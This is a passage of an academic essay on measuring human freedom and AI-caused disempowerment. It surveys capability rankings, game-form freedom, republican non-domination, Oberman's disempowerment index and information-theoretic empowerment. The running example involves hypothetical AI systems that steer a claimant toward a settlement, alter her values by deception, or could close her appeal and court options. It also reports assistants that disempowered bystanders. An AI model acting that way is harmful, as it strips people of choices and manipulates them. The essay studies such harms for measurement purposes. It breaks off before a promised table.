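Ana scores 45. Ben does best with 45 units of travel and 5 of conversation, which gives him 15, and Carla also scores 15. Measuring travel in different units would multiply everyone's score by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged, which is useful because travel and conversation have no common unit. However, the score depends on a single vector, so the rule ignores the rest of the set, much as indirect utility does. It also gives zero to anyone who cannot achieve one of the functionings at all, however much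 of the other she can achieve.

The same example shows that equal capability can mean two things. The first is equal scores: if the three people share 770 euros, giving Ana 110 and the others 330 each brings every score to 55. The second is making the set of vectors that all three can achieve as large as possible. One way to do this is to give Ana 70 euros and the others 350 each, so that everyone can reach 35 units of both functionings. Ana's score then falls to 35, while the others' scores rise to about 58.

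A second approach uses a reference vector for the direction in which a society is developing. Gaertner and Xu (2006), in *Capability Sets as the Basis of a New Measure of Human Development*, propose a measure for cases where this direction is uncertain. When the direction is known, the simplest measure is how far each set extends along it. With 90 euros each, Ben and Carla tie at 9 units of travel and 9 of conversation if the two are to grow equally. If the society is moving towards two units of travel for every unit of conversation, Ben can reach 16.4 and 8.2, while Carla can reach only 9.5 and 4.7. Reversing the proportions puts Carla ahead. A cautious observer could require one set to extend at least as far as the other in every direction, but this is equivalent to ranking by set inclusion.

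The reference can also be a starting point. In *Reference-dependent rankings of sets in characteristics space*, Gaertner and Xu (2011) characterise a ranking in which a person judges sets by how far they expand from a reference level in appropriate directions. Their options are combinations of goods' characteristics, but the idea suits disempowerment, where the natural reference level is what people could do before an AI system arrived.

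Farina, Peluso and Savaglio (2003), in *Ranking opportunity sets in the space of functionings*, rank sets by their straight-line distance from a target, such as an average level of functioning or a kind of poverty line. The set whose nearest vector is closer to the target ranks higher. If both sets contain the target, one ranks higher only if it extends beyond the other in every functioning, and otherwise they tie.

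Their axioms treat only part of a set as essential. If the target lies outside a set, the essential part offers as much opportunity as the whole and contains nothing above the target in any functioning, so a doctorate would not count towards a target of basic schooling. The essential part must also leave enough choice that, from the vector nearest the target, a person can gain more of any one functioning by giving up some of the others. Given this condition, the distance rule is the only one that meets their other axioms, which include requirements that larger sets rank higher and that shrinking two sets in the same proportion never changes which is better.

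The rule has two defects that would be serious in a measure of lost power. First, its results depend on the units used. If Ben and Carla have 90 euros each and the target is 40 units of each functioning, both are about 34 from the target. Counting single journeys instead of return journeys doubles every travel figure, including the target. Ben's distance is still about 34, but Carla's becomes 67, although neither has gained or lost anything.

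The other defect concerns people who can already reach the target. Suppose the target is 10 units of each functioning and a woman can have up to 40 of each. One change raises her limit on travel to 100 units but lowers her limit on conversation to 20. A second change sets both limits to 30. Each change produces a tie, because neither set extends beyond the other in both functionings. But the first set ranks above the last, since it allows more of both. The ranking is therefore not transitive, and two changes that each count as harmless can add up to a loss.

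### Dominance and local standards

In his Tanner Lectures on the standard of living, Sen starts from a dominance principle that seems hard to dispute. A life with more of some valued thing than another life, and no less of any, has a higher standard of living. This principle leaves many pairs of lives unranked, and it may seem reasonable to let local values settle those cases. One community might care more about health, and another about taking part in public life.

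*Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2007) shows that even a weak form of dominance conflicts with minimal respect for such differences. *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2008) proves a more general result, which also requires the ranking to be transitive and continuous. Continuity here means that a very small loss cannot overturn a strict preference.

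To see why, take two lives. The civic life has 4 units of health and 8 of participation, and the healthy life has 8 of health and 4 of participation. In a northern town people value participation more, so a northerner is better off with the civic life. In a southern town people value health more, so a southerner is better off with the healthy life. Then:

- A northerner with slightly less than the civic life, say 3.9 and 7.9, is still better off than a northerner with the healthy life, by continuity.
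- A northerner with the healthy life is at least as well off as a southerner with 7.9 and 3.9, by dominance.
- That southerner is better off than a southerner with the civic life, again by continuity.
- A southerner with the civic life is at least as well off as the northerner with 3.9 and 7.9, by dominance.

The last comparison leads back to the first person, so she counts as better off than herself. The proof does not require every pair to be comparable, so leaving other pairs unranked does not avoid the contradiction. *Liberal resourcism* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion about theories that compare people by their resources but respect each person's own conception of a good life.

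One could avoid the conflict by applying a single standard everywhere, or accept that someone with more of everything may be worse off. Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *Multidimensional Well-Being, Deprivation and Inequality*, explore weaker forms of dominance that compare only very well-off people with very badly-off ones. They also prove that a similar conflict arises when comparing freedom, so it remains even if we compare the sets people choose from instead of the lives they lead.

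The same problem can arise when an evaluator compares a person only with her own earlier position. If an AI system has changed what she values, her earlier and later selves can take the places of the northerner and the southerner. The evaluator must then give up one of the conditions or decide whether to use her earlier or later values.

### Who chooses the functionings

All these rules need a list of functionings, and the main writers on capabilities disagree about where it should come from. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a list of ten central capabilities. These are the abilities to stay alive, be healthy, be safe from assault, think, feel, plan one's own life, form ties with other people, relate to animals and nature, play, and have some control over one's surroundings. She holds that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each, though societies may specify them differently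 and the list is open to revision.

Sen declines to endorse one fixed list. He argues that the choice of functionings and their weights should depend on the purpose of the evaluation and on public reasoning, rather than be settled in advance by theorists. In 2003, Ingrid Robeyns proposed a procedure for drawing up a list. It requires whoever draws up the list to state and defend it openly, explain how they arrived at it, and fit it to the context. They must also write down an ideal list before cutting it to match the available data, and make sure that it leaves out nothing important.

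An AI system that advises much of the population could influence the public reasoning on which Sen relies, as well as any reference preferences drawn from what people currently want. Nussbaum's fixed list is harder to influence, but it may miss a kind of dependence that nobody had considered when it was written. Robeyns's procedure at least leaves a record, so outsiders can see when someone removed an item and what reason they gave.

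Agreeing on a list would still not settle the weights or any reference direction or target. Farina and colleagues acknowledge that their rule leaves open the central question of how to justify one target for everybody in a society.

### What surveys can observe

A survey can record that a woman is in poor health or left school early, but it can't directly record the other lives she could have led. Farina and colleagues compare people in the same income group in Italy and Germany. In Italy's two lowest income groups, a larger share of people in the south than in the north had both the worst health and the worst education. This suggests that conversion factors differ between regions, because people with similar incomes end up with different functionings. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from what people were able to do and how much from what they chose.

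*A capabilities approach to standard of living and disability costs* tries to measure the capability set more directly. It uses two large British surveys to assess what older people can do, organised around five things they value: attachment, security, having a role, enjoyment and control. The capability set is a better target for measurement but a more difficult one, because even people who are asked directly what they could do have to judge alternatives they may never have tried.

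AI assistants widen the gap. Suppose two people each submit a well-argued appeal with an assistant's help, but only one of them could have written it alone. Their achieved functionings are identical. So are their capability sets if the assistant counts among their resources, as it does in London and Heidari's framework when a person can buy access to it. Their capability sets differ only when measured without the assistant. A person's set without the assistant may shrink over the years as skills decline with disuse, even while the set with it keeps growing. London and Heidari observe that people who depend on a system for something critical become especially vulnerable to its faults. Reporting both sets would show that dependence.

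### Whether a hearing counts

In the claimant's case, the comparison between A and B depends on whether the list of functionings includes being heard by an official. Suppose we rate being heard and financial security from 0 to 10. Her small income gives her a 2 for security, and her ability to write letters to the office gives her a 1 for being heard. An appeal raises being heard to 6, and the settlement raises security to 6. A lawsuit changes neither rating, so it counts only if we add a hearing in court to the list.

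| Rule | Only financial security counts | Being heard by an official also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Set inclusion | Tie | A ranks higher |
| Square root of the product (security alone in the first case) | Tie, 6 to 6 | A ranks higher, 3.5 to 2.4 |
| Furthest point with equal levels | Tie, 6 to 6 | A ranks higher, 2 to 1 |
| Distance to a target of 6 for each functioning | Tie, both reach it | A ranks higher, with a distance of 4 against 5 |
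| Distance to a target of 6 for security and 2 for being heard | Tie, both reach it | Tie, with a distance of 1 for each |

If only money counts, the settlement gives her everything that A offered, and she loses nothing when the appeal and the court are closed to her. If being heard also counts, most of the rules show a loss. The rule in the last row does not, because the settlement comes so close to a modest target that the appeal does not affect the result. The theorems behind the rules assume that people can mix their options, but the claimant cannot half appeal and half settle, so the table extends the rules beyond those theorems in all cases.

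Duplicate options never count as a gain here. The five smaller offers give her less security than the best one and nothing else, so they add no vector that she could not already achieve. There is therefore no need to decide which offers are similar. But choosing the list now requires just as much judgment, and neither list in the table would show a loss if only the court had closed.

### Two conditions for AI systems

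London and Heidari apply capabilities to AI without ranking all sets. They propose two necessary conditions for an AI system, or anyone else, to change a person's circumstances permissibly:

- If she could previously live in a way that met a minimum standard for every basic capability at once, she must still be able to do so. They use Nussbaum's ten capabilities as their example of what the standard could cover.
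- For each of the best lives she could previously have led, she must still have one that is at least as good for every one of her own life goals. A life is among the best if no available alternative serves one goal better and the others at least as well.

Whether moving the claimant from A to B breaks the first condition depends on the minimum standard. If she is entitled to at least level 2 for security and level 3 for being heard, the appeal met this standard in A, but nothing in B does. If level 1 for being heard is enough, the settlement in B meets the standard. Whether the move breaks the second condition depends on what she values. If she values both security and being heard, the appeal was one of her best options, and nothing in B matches it. If she cares only about money, the move doesn't break the second condition.

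If a system persuades her that a hearing is unimportant and then closes the appeal, the closure may not count against the system under the second condition, but it still does under the first if the standard includes a hearing. London and Heidari rely on a person's well-informed, considered values instead of her passing preferences, so a change produced by deception should not count. But they treat those values as fixed and do not say how to judge a system that gradually alters them.

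London and Heidari also distinguish trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A voice-controlled speaker that saves someone from reaching for her phone lets her do something new, but for many users it does not advance any plan they care about. An assistant that helps an older woman plan and cook meals as her memory declines, however, may preserve her independence. A measure that increased with every addition to a capability set would count both as gains in freedom. London and Heidari do not intend software to check their conditions automatically, whereas Heitzig and Potham, whose measure of goal-attainment power is inspired by the capability approach, want a quantity that an AI system can maximise.

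Steering passes both formal conditions, because they concern what the claimant could do before she chooses, and all three actions still work. But it fits London and Heidari's verbal definition of domination, under which one party has enough influence over another's information or circumstances to get the choice it wants, whatever the other values. The formal conditions also miss revocability, which arguably fits this definition because a system could get the claimant to settle by closing the alternatives.

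Unreliability also fits the framework poorly, because the claimant in C chooses among lotteries rather than functioning vectors. Pattanaik and Xu argue in their 2024 book that the problem is general, because what a person achieves often depends on other people's actions as well as her own. Describing her freedom as a set of vectors from which she can pick one is therefore unrealistic. In E, for example, whether an official hears the claimant's appeal depends on what she does and on whether the system leaves the appeal open.

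## Options that depend on what an AI system or another person does

An opportunity set contains only what a person can get by choosing it. But what people get often depends on other people's choices too, and it is then unclear which options belong in the set.

Barberà and colleagues credit Kaushik Basu with pointing out the problem and illustrate it with two people who trade two goods. Suppose a baker has 10 loaves, a cheesemaker has 10 cheeses, and each wants to hold half of their wealth in bread and half in cheese. They trade five loaves for five cheeses, so a cheese costs one loaf. At that price, the baker could afford nine cheeses and have one loaf left, which suggests that this combination is in her opportunity set. But the cheesemaker never sells more than five cheeses, because he keeps half of his wealth in cheese, and that is five cheeses at any price. If the baker offered more bread,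 the price of cheese would rise.

The dependence of one party's options on another's actions matters a good deal when there are only two parties and one is an AI system that can remove options the other relies on, but hardly at all in a market with thousands of traders, where one person's purchases barely affect the price.

### Scarce options

Other people can also limit someone's options in a simpler way, by using them up. If a court has time for only 50 more cases this year, not everyone can have the option of suing. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy's theorem, which justifies adding up weights on options, concerns this kind of dependence. The theorem requires that merely reallocating options cannot make everybody freer. Additive weights that are the same for everyone meet this condition, because reallocation leaves the total weight unchanged, so one person can gain only if another loses.

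The theorem's condition is harder to accept when some options are similar. Suppose one household has two similar cars, another has two similar bicycles, and they trade a car for a bicycle. Each household now has two different ways to travel, so under the similarity-class rule both scores rise from 1 to 2. The condition rules out both scores rising, although most people would probably say both households had gained.

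Additive weights suit cases in which people compete for the same distinct thing. An AI assistant that books court dates for its user may leave none for anyone else, and in experiments, assistants that empowered one person have disempowered bystanders. But Barberà and colleagues stress that scarcity is very different from interaction. Once we know who has a court date, we know each person's options. In an interaction, a person chooses only an action, and the outcome also depends on what others do.

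### Ranking game forms

A game form describes which actions each person can take and what outcome each combination of actions produces, but not anyone's preferences. *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets, 2006) proposes ranking game forms instead of opportunity sets. In one of its examples, a man walks in a forest every weekend until a new law lets his neighbours hunt there. He can still walk there, but he may stop for fear of being shot. Giving some people more options can also benefit others. If a country that has allowed only traditional medicine lets doctors practise modern medicine too, patients may live longer.

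Bervoets characterises two rankings of game forms, both based on the person's own preferences over outcomes. Max ranks game forms by the best outcome that could occur. MaxMin takes the worst outcome that each of her actions could lead to, and ranks game forms by the best of these. Suppose a tolerant non-smoker likes other diners to be able to smoke a little but hates heavy smoke. Max ranks a restaurant with a smoking area above one without, because the others might smoke only a little. MaxMin ranks it lower, because they might smoke a lot.

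The characterisations of Max and MaxMin share two axioms. Under the first, if everybody has only one action, the ranking follows the person's preferences over the resulting outcomes. Under the second, giving her an extra action changes nothing if she would be worse off with that action alone than with those she already has. The main difference is that Max requires that giving other people more actions never reduces her freedom, whereas MaxMin requires that it never increases it. A fourth axiom limits these effects. In MaxMin's version, if she would be better off were another person able to take only some new action, adding that action to his existing ones cannot make her worse off.

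Bervoets considers Max too naive and MaxMin more acceptable. He regrets that each rule depends on a single outcome and treats other people's options as either always good or always bad for the person choosing.

Bervoets later tried to do without preferences. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (2009), he counts the outcomes that remain possible after a person has acted. His CardMin rule uses the count for the action that leaves the fewest outcomes open, and his CardMax rule uses the count for the action that leaves the most. A lower count is better under both. The claimant's appeal leaves one possible outcome in A but two in E, where the system might close the appeal and leave her to settle. CardMax therefore ranks E below A. CardMin ranks them equally, because settling has a certain result in both. But these rules measure predictability, which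 Bervoets regards as only one part of freedom, so a system that imposed a settlement on her would get a perfect score under either rule.

### Taking behaviour as given

Another approach, taken in Sher's *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (2015), is to evaluate the set of outcomes that a person can reach if other people go on behaving as they do. Suppose that person shares a bicycle that is missing a third of the time. For each place she might want to visit, her set contains a lottery that takes her there with probability 2/3 and keeps her at home with probability 1/3. The others may want to ride the bicycle only a sixth of the time but store it in their rooms to have it when they need it. The same sharing rules would then give everyone more freedom if people stopped hoarding the bicycle.

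Sher values these sets by their attributes, as Nehring and Puppe do. In the simplest case, each attribute adds its weight multiplied by the highest probability with which the person can bring it about. If the three kinds of outcome are the only attributes and each has a weight of 1, the claimant scores 3 in A, 1 in B and 1.5 in C. The score therefore falls both when she loses different options and when her options become less reliable. She still scores 3 in D and E, because every route works as long as the system behaves as it has so far.

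Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, also takes account of what the person herself is likely to do. He ranks what he calls processes, each of which combines a game form with probabilities for the strategies that people choose. His six axioms concern a policy maker who has to compare institutions without knowing who will occupy which role:

- Rationality: the ranking is complete and transitive.
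- Continuity: small changes in how people are likely to behave do not suddenly change the ranking.
- Outcome equivalence: two processes tie if people choose among the same chances of the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
- Lottery independence: if nobody's choices make a difference, mixing two processes with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change their order.
- Strategy independence: the value of letting a person, and not chance, choose between some strategies does not depend on her other choices.
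- Subprocess monotonicity: improving one part of a game improves the whole, provided that the outcomes of that part do not occur elsewhere in the game.

The last axiom needs its proviso because replacing "sit" with "stand" would leave only standing to someone who could previously choose between the two, even though the replacement might seem harmless in itself.

If at least four pairs of outcomes matter for each person, a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if it adds up two components for every person. The first is the expected value that the policy maker places on the outcomes. The second is a constant multiplied by

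F = the sum over strategies s of p(s) × the sum over outcomes x of p(x | s) × log[p(x | s) / p(x)].

Here p(s) is the probability that the person chooses strategy s, p(x | s) is the probability of outcome x if she does, and p(x) is the overall probability of x. F is the mutual information between strategies and outcomes. If her choices make no difference, p(x | s) equals p(x) and F is 0. If she has full control and chooses among n outcomes equally often, F is log n, which gives the same ranking as counting. The axioms do not fix the constant, which could be negative, so someone can accept them without valuing freedom.

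Rommeswinkel's main example is the segregated buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the 1950s. When a driver told a black passenger to give up her seat, she could refuse, as Rosa Parks did in 1955, but the police arrested those who refused, and nearly everyone gave way. A list of options would include refusing, but F gives it little weight because so few people did it. If one passenger in a thousand refuses and goes to jail, F is about 0.01 bits for these passengers, where one bit is the score for full control over two equally likely outcomes. F ignores how good or bad an outcome is, so the score would rise if more passengers refused and went to jail. Only the first component of the ranking can correct for this.

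The formula also applies to trade, where a person's strategy is her plan for what to buy and how much to work in each possible situation. F then measures how much her tastes, rather than her abilities or economic shocks, determine what she ends up with.

Suppose again that people in the claimant's position want a settlement with probability 0.5, a court hearing with probability 0.3 and an appeal with probability 0.2. F is then 1.49 bits in A. It falls to 0 in B if everyone takes the highest offer, and to 0.08 in C, where the action has little influence on the outcome. The score for D depends on whether following the advice counts as her own choice. If it does, F is 0.57 bits, because she settles 90% of the time. If we attribute her compliance to the system and measure only the influence of what she wants, F is 0.21 bits.

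E scores the same as A, because outcome equivalence disregards actions that nobody takes. Rommeswinkel's practical reason for this is that an observer can never rule out that a bus passenger could have built her own vehicle, and such possibilities should not affect the score unless somebody acts on them. But the axiom also disregards the system's unused ability to close the court. That ability would lower F only if it changed people's behaviour, for example if claimants stopped suing because they expected the system to end their cases halfway through.

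### Options that last only as long as someone allows

On the republican view of freedom, which Philip Pettit set out in 1997, E is a loss even if nobody changes their behaviour, because people are free only if nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their choices. Cote gives the classic example of a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The master could change his mind at any moment, so everything the slave does depends on the master's permission. Carter's measure discounts options by the probability that someone will prevent them, so it rates this slave as almost as free as anyone else if the master is unlikely to interfere.

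Van Hees has characterised three rankings that compare the options technically possible for a person with those that other people also permit. They rank situations by the number of permitted options, by how few possible options others forbid, or by the share of possible options that others permit. All three tie E with A, because the system has forbidden nothing.

Amartya Sen uses three cases to show that being independent of others differs from being able to do things. A disabled woman may have nobody to help her with everyday tasks, she may get help from a charity, or she may employ well-paid helpers who follow her instructions. Under the capability approach, help from the charity and help from employees are equally good, because she can do the same things with either. Under Pettit's standard, having no help is no worse than relying on the charity, because she depends on other people's will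 in both cases. Sen concludes that each approach captures something the other misses.

Pettit does not count power as reducing freedom if its holders must follow procedures that take account of the interests of those affected. This may distinguish the AI system from a parliament that could abolish the appeal. Christian List and Laura Valentini object that calling someone unfree should prompt us to ask whether a constraint is justified, and a definition that already leaves out justified constraints cannot do this. By their standard, the parliament's power also reduces the claimant's freedom.

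Cote measures an option's robustness by how much the world would have to change for the option to disappear. Robustness differs from probability, because a master who is very unlikely to interfere may still be able to do so very easily. A parliament has to draft, debate and pass a bill to abolish the appeal, whereas the system may need only a single instruction. The appeal is therefore less robust in E than in A, whether or not either party's power is legitimate.

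An option could then belong to an opportunity set to a degree. For illustration, the appeal and the court might each have a degree of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in E, and the settlement a degree of 1 in both. The degrees would add up to 2.8 in A and 1.4 in E. But someone has to judge the distances between possible worlds, and people may disagree about these even more than about how likely the system is to act.

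### What a person can guarantee

Oberman avoids such distances by considering the worst that another party could do. He starts with a person acting alone over many rounds, where her action in each round affects which state the world enters next. He represents the future that each policy would bring about by the share of time she would spend in each state taking each action, with each round counting γ times as much as the one before, for some γ between 0 and 1. One state gives her at least as much power as another if the set of futures she can bring about from it contains the other's.

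The set of futures a person can reach in the first state contains the set she can reach in the second exactly when her best attainable value is at least as high in the first state under every utility function. If the first set contains the second, its best future cannot be worse. For the converse, suppose that some future in the second set lies outside the first. Because the first set is convex, a plane separates it from that future. The value of a future is a weighted sum of the shares it records, so we can choose a utility function that increases across the plane toward the outside future. Under this function, the outside future has a higher value than every future in the first set, so her best attainable value is higher in the second state.

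The order has the same structure as Foster's effective freedom ranking, but each comparison must hold under every utility function. Applied to outcomes alone, it ranks A above C, because the claimant could imitate C's lotteries in A by choosing at random. A and B remain unranked unless we treat all settlements as the same, because some utility function ranks the lowest offer above everything else. The full version is even stricter because it records the starting state. Someone who starts at home always spends her first round there, so she cannot exactly reproduce the future of a person who starts at work and never goes home. The order is therefore most useful for comparing the same state under different amounts of outside influence, which is mainly how Oberman uses it.

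Any measure that assigns a number to every situation therefore adds an input that people could dispute, such as a single utility function or a probability distribution over many utility functions. Oberman uses the person's original utility function.

He then adds an AI advisor. In each round, the person follows its advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she had planned without using the advice. Her guaranteed value is

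W = the maximum over her policies of the minimum, over the advisor's messages, of the value she attains.

This resembles MaxMin, but Oberman calculates W for every utility function and defines the person's power as the full set of these values. If the advisor can recommend anything the person could do alone, a higher ε never increases W, because a more influential advisor can imitate a less influential one by sometimes recommending what the person was going to do anyway. Even a little influence can matter over a long period, because one bad step can spoil many later rounds. With γ = 0.9, Oberman's bound allows an advisor that controls 5% of the person's behaviour to reduce the person's total value by as much as half of the maximum.

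W may overstate the loss for someone who reads advice critically. A driver advised to turn might infer that there is traffic ahead and find a different route. Oberman shows that a person who can use messages this way can guarantee at least as much as one who cannot.

His index of disempowerment is what the person could have attained alone at the start, minus what she can now expect given how the advisor actually behaves. It equals

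displacement term + channel term − credit for help.

The displacement term is how much less she could attain alone now than at the start, because the world has moved to a worse state. The channel term is what she could attain alone now minus what she can guarantee under the advisor's influence. The credit is how much her expected result exceeds that guarantee, because the advisor is not doing its worst. For example, if she could have attained 10 alone at the start, could attain 8 alone now, can guarantee 5, and expects 7, the index is (10 − 8) + (8 − 5) − (7 − 5) = 3.

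In Oberman's minimal example, a person chooses in every round between a hard task, which she values at 1, and an easy one, which she values at 0. Alone, she would always choose the hard task. An advisor that recommends the easy task gets her to choose it with probability ε, so her guaranteed value per round is 1 − ε. If the advisor always recommends the hard task, she gets a value of 1 per round. The channel term and the credit are then both ε per round, and the index is 0. The index therefore does not reflect that she could not fully resist if the advice changed, and so can still guarantee only 1 − ε.

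### Whether an unused power should count

Oberman's advisor can only talk, but we can apply the same worst-case reasoning to a system that can close the appeal and the court. If the claimant can still settle when the system closes both, she can guarantee only one option in E, compared with three in A.

In the table, the kind of outcome she wants is again worth 10 and any other kind is worth 0. In C, chance determines the outcome, so the figures are expected values. In D, the worst case is that the system changes its advice to whatever would harm her most.

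| Situation | Kinds of outcome she can guarantee | Guaranteed value if she wants to settle | Guaranteed value if she wants to sue | Rommeswinkel's F, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, baseline | 3 | 10 | 10 | 1.49 |
| B, duplication | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, unreliability | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.08 |
| D, steering | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.57 or 0.21 |
| E, revocability | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.49 |

Counting only guaranteed options makes E a loss, but it also makes E equal to B, where the other routes are already gone. This seems too harsh, since a woman who wants to sue may well get her hearing in E and certainly will not in B. If the system has a 20% chance of closing the court, her expected value in E is 8, while her guaranteed value is 0.

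One reason to prefer the guarantee is that the 20% describes the system's present inclinations, which she does not control. The slave's position would not be much better if he learned that his master was 99% certain to remain kind. An estimate based on a system's past behavior may also become inaccurate after the developer changes the system.

Yet the parliament also has a power it hasn't used, which is to abolish the appeal. If the worst case includes this power, she cannot guarantee an appeal even in A, so the move from A to E reduces the outcomes she can guarantee from two to one instead of from three to one. The measured loss therefore depends on whether the parliament counts as a possible opponent, like the system, or as part of the background. Pettit would justify leaving the parliament out because procedures bind it, and Cote because acting is much harder for the parliament than for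 the system.

Worst-case measures also assign no value to help that a person cannot insist on. Allowing doctors to practise modern medicine does not raise a patient's guaranteed value, because the doctors might choose not to use it. An AI system that becomes able to find evidence for the claimant's appeal adds nothing to her guarantee unless she can make it search. A measure of human power that included only guarantees would therefore leave out much useful assistance.

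It therefore makes sense to report both what a person can guarantee and what she can expect if others keep behaving as they do. The gap between the two shows how much she depends on their goodwill. If the claimant wants to sue and the system is certain to leave the court open, she can expect 10 in E but can guarantee only 0. A law that reliably prevented the system from closing the court would raise her guarantee to 10, even though her case would turn out the same.

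## Empowerment in reinforcement learning: channel capacity

Rommeswinkel's F measures how much people's choices influence outcomes, given how they are likely to choose. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions to take, had already developed a similar measure, channel-capacity empowerment. It uses the choices that would give people the most influence instead of the ones they are likely to make. This brings it closer to a ranking of opportunity sets, because it depends only on what a person could do.

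Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a goal that an animal or robot could pursue when it had no particular task. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out how owning one would affect them in the long run.

### Entropy, information and capacity

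Entropy measures uncertainty about which of several things will happen. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H = − the sum over outcomes x of p(x) × log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0.

Mutual information, the quantity behind F, is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Between a person's actions and the state of the world afterwards, it is

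I(actions; state) = H(state) − H(state | actions),

where the last term is the average uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the actions. Suppose a traveller tosses a coin to choose between a train to the city and a bus to the coast. An observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about where she will end up, and has none after learning what she took, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

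The mutual information also depends on how often she takes each vehicle. If she takes the train 90% of the time, it is only 0.47 bits. Channel capacity, a concept from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is the highest mutual information that any set of probabilities for her choices can produce. Here it is still 1 bit. Empowerment over n steps is the channel capacity from sequences of n actions to the state that follows them.

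The probabilities that achieve this maximum are used only to score the person's position, not to predict or recommend what she will do. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent that maximises its own empowerment, which might prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff but would not jump.

If every sequence of actions has one certain result, the term H(state | actions) is 0. The entropy of the state is then highest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. Klyubin and colleagues illustrated this with a maze of 100 squares, in which an agent could move in four directions or stay put. The agent's five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares).

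### How to compute it

When actions have uncertain results, the usual way to compute the channel capacity is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action the same probability. It then measures how much each action's distribution of outcomes differs from the average distribution over all actions, and shifts probability toward the actions that differ more. It repeats the measurement and the shift until its estimate of the capacity stops changing.

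Suppose the traveller can also take a taxi whose driver goes to the city or the coast with equal probability. The algorithm first gives each vehicle a probability of one third. The taxi's distribution of outcomes matches the average over the three vehicles, so its probability falls to 20% after one round and 11% after two, while the train and the bus share the rest. The estimate approaches 1 bit, because the taxi adds nothing to what she can already do.

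The number of action sequences grows quickly with their length. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) considers the algorithm too slow for a robot that has to act in real time and proposes a faster replacement. When actions and states vary continuously, researchers often assume that outcomes are proportional to actions, plus random noise, because a standard formula then gives the capacity. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) takes this approach.

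In large settings, researchers can train a neural network to guess from the final state which actions led to it. If q(actions | state) is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, then

I(actions; state) ≥ H(actions) + the average of log₂ q(actions | state).

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the same bound with a person's goal in place of her actions. The right-hand side can't exceed the true value, so a poorly trained network underestimates empowerment. Salge and Polani point out that errors in a system's model of the world have the same effect as real noise. A person may therefore appear to have less power than she does if the system models her behaviour or surroundings badly.

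### Testing the three axioms

Whether empowerment satisfies Pattanaik and Xu's three axioms depends on whether the options are outcomes or actions. Suppose first that they are outcomes and the person can bring about any of them with certainty. Empowerment is then log₂ of the number of outcomes, so it ranks sets exactly as counting does. Any set with a single outcome scores log₂ 1 = 0, so no-choice indifference holds. A set with two outcomes scores 1 bit, more than either outcome alone, so simple expansion monotonicity holds. Adding the same new outcome to two sets raises both counts by one, which doesn't change how they compare, so strong independence holds.

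However, researchers normally calculate empowerment from actions, and two actions can have the same result. Suppose the traveller's possible options are a fast train to the city, a slow train to the city and a bus to the coast, and only her destination matters. Each option alone scores 0, so {fast train} ties with {bus}. If we add the slow train to both, {fast train, slow train} still scores 0, but {bus, slow train} scores 1 bit. This violates strong independence, which requires the tie to remain. Simple expansion monotonicity also fails, because adding the slow train to {fast train} does not raise the score. No-choice indifference still holds, since someone with only one action cannot influence the outcome by choosing.

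These failures are arguably an advantage, because the main fault of the cardinality ranking is that it counts near-copies as separate options. Without noise, empowerment gives the same ranking as Pattanaik and Xu's similarity classes if two actions count as similar whenever they lead to the same state. The designer then has to decide which states are different instead of judging which actions are similar.

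With noise, strong independence can fail even if no two actions are equivalent. The fast train alone and the unreliable taxi alone both score 0. If we add the bus to each, {fast train, bus} scores 1 bit but {taxi, bus} scores 0.32 bits, because someone who arrives at the coast could have taken either the taxi or the bus.

### Suppes's entropy of choices

Entropy was used in social choice theory before Klyubin and colleagues wrote about empowerment. In *The nature and measurement of freedom*, Suppes (1996) proposed measuring the freedom of an election or a market by the entropy of the choices people make. Applied to the popular vote in American presidential elections, this measure ranks 1860 and 1912 as the freest, at 1.87 bits each, and Lyndon Johnson's landslide in 1964 as the least free, at 0.98 bits. If people divide evenly among n options, the entropy is log₂ n, so the measure again gives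 the same ranking as counting the options.

If choices divide unevenly among the options, entropy scores them lower than counting the options would. Suppes concedes that a fair and open campaign can end in a 90% to 10% split, which scores 0.47 bits. He replies that results are much easier to measure than the conditions of a campaign, and that he would be surprised to find a free process that regularly produced unfree results. He also denies that more freedom in this sense is always better, since a vote split evenly among many candidates could make a country hard to govern.

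Ken Binmore asked Suppes about an election between two practically identical candidates. Suppes proposed listing the yes-or-no properties that matter, sorting the candidates into types by those properties, and calculating the entropy of the types. A choice between two candidates of the same type then offers no freedom. This method is close to the similarity classes, and it also needs someone to decide which properties matter.

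For repeated choices, Suppes measures how uncertain the next choice is given the earlier ones. A shopper who always returns to the same seller scores 0, even if she could switch at any time. *Measuring Consumer Freedom* develops an entropy index for consumers. The index was flat from 2004 to 2009 and then rose substantially, partly because people spread their spending more evenly across goods. Such a rise could come from better access to goods or a change in tastes.

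F equals Suppes's measure if each choice leads with certainty to a different outcome. Otherwise F can be lower, because it measures only how much choices influence outcomes.

### The five situations in bits

The table uses the same assumptions for Suppes's measure as for F about what people in the claimant's position want and which offer they take in B.

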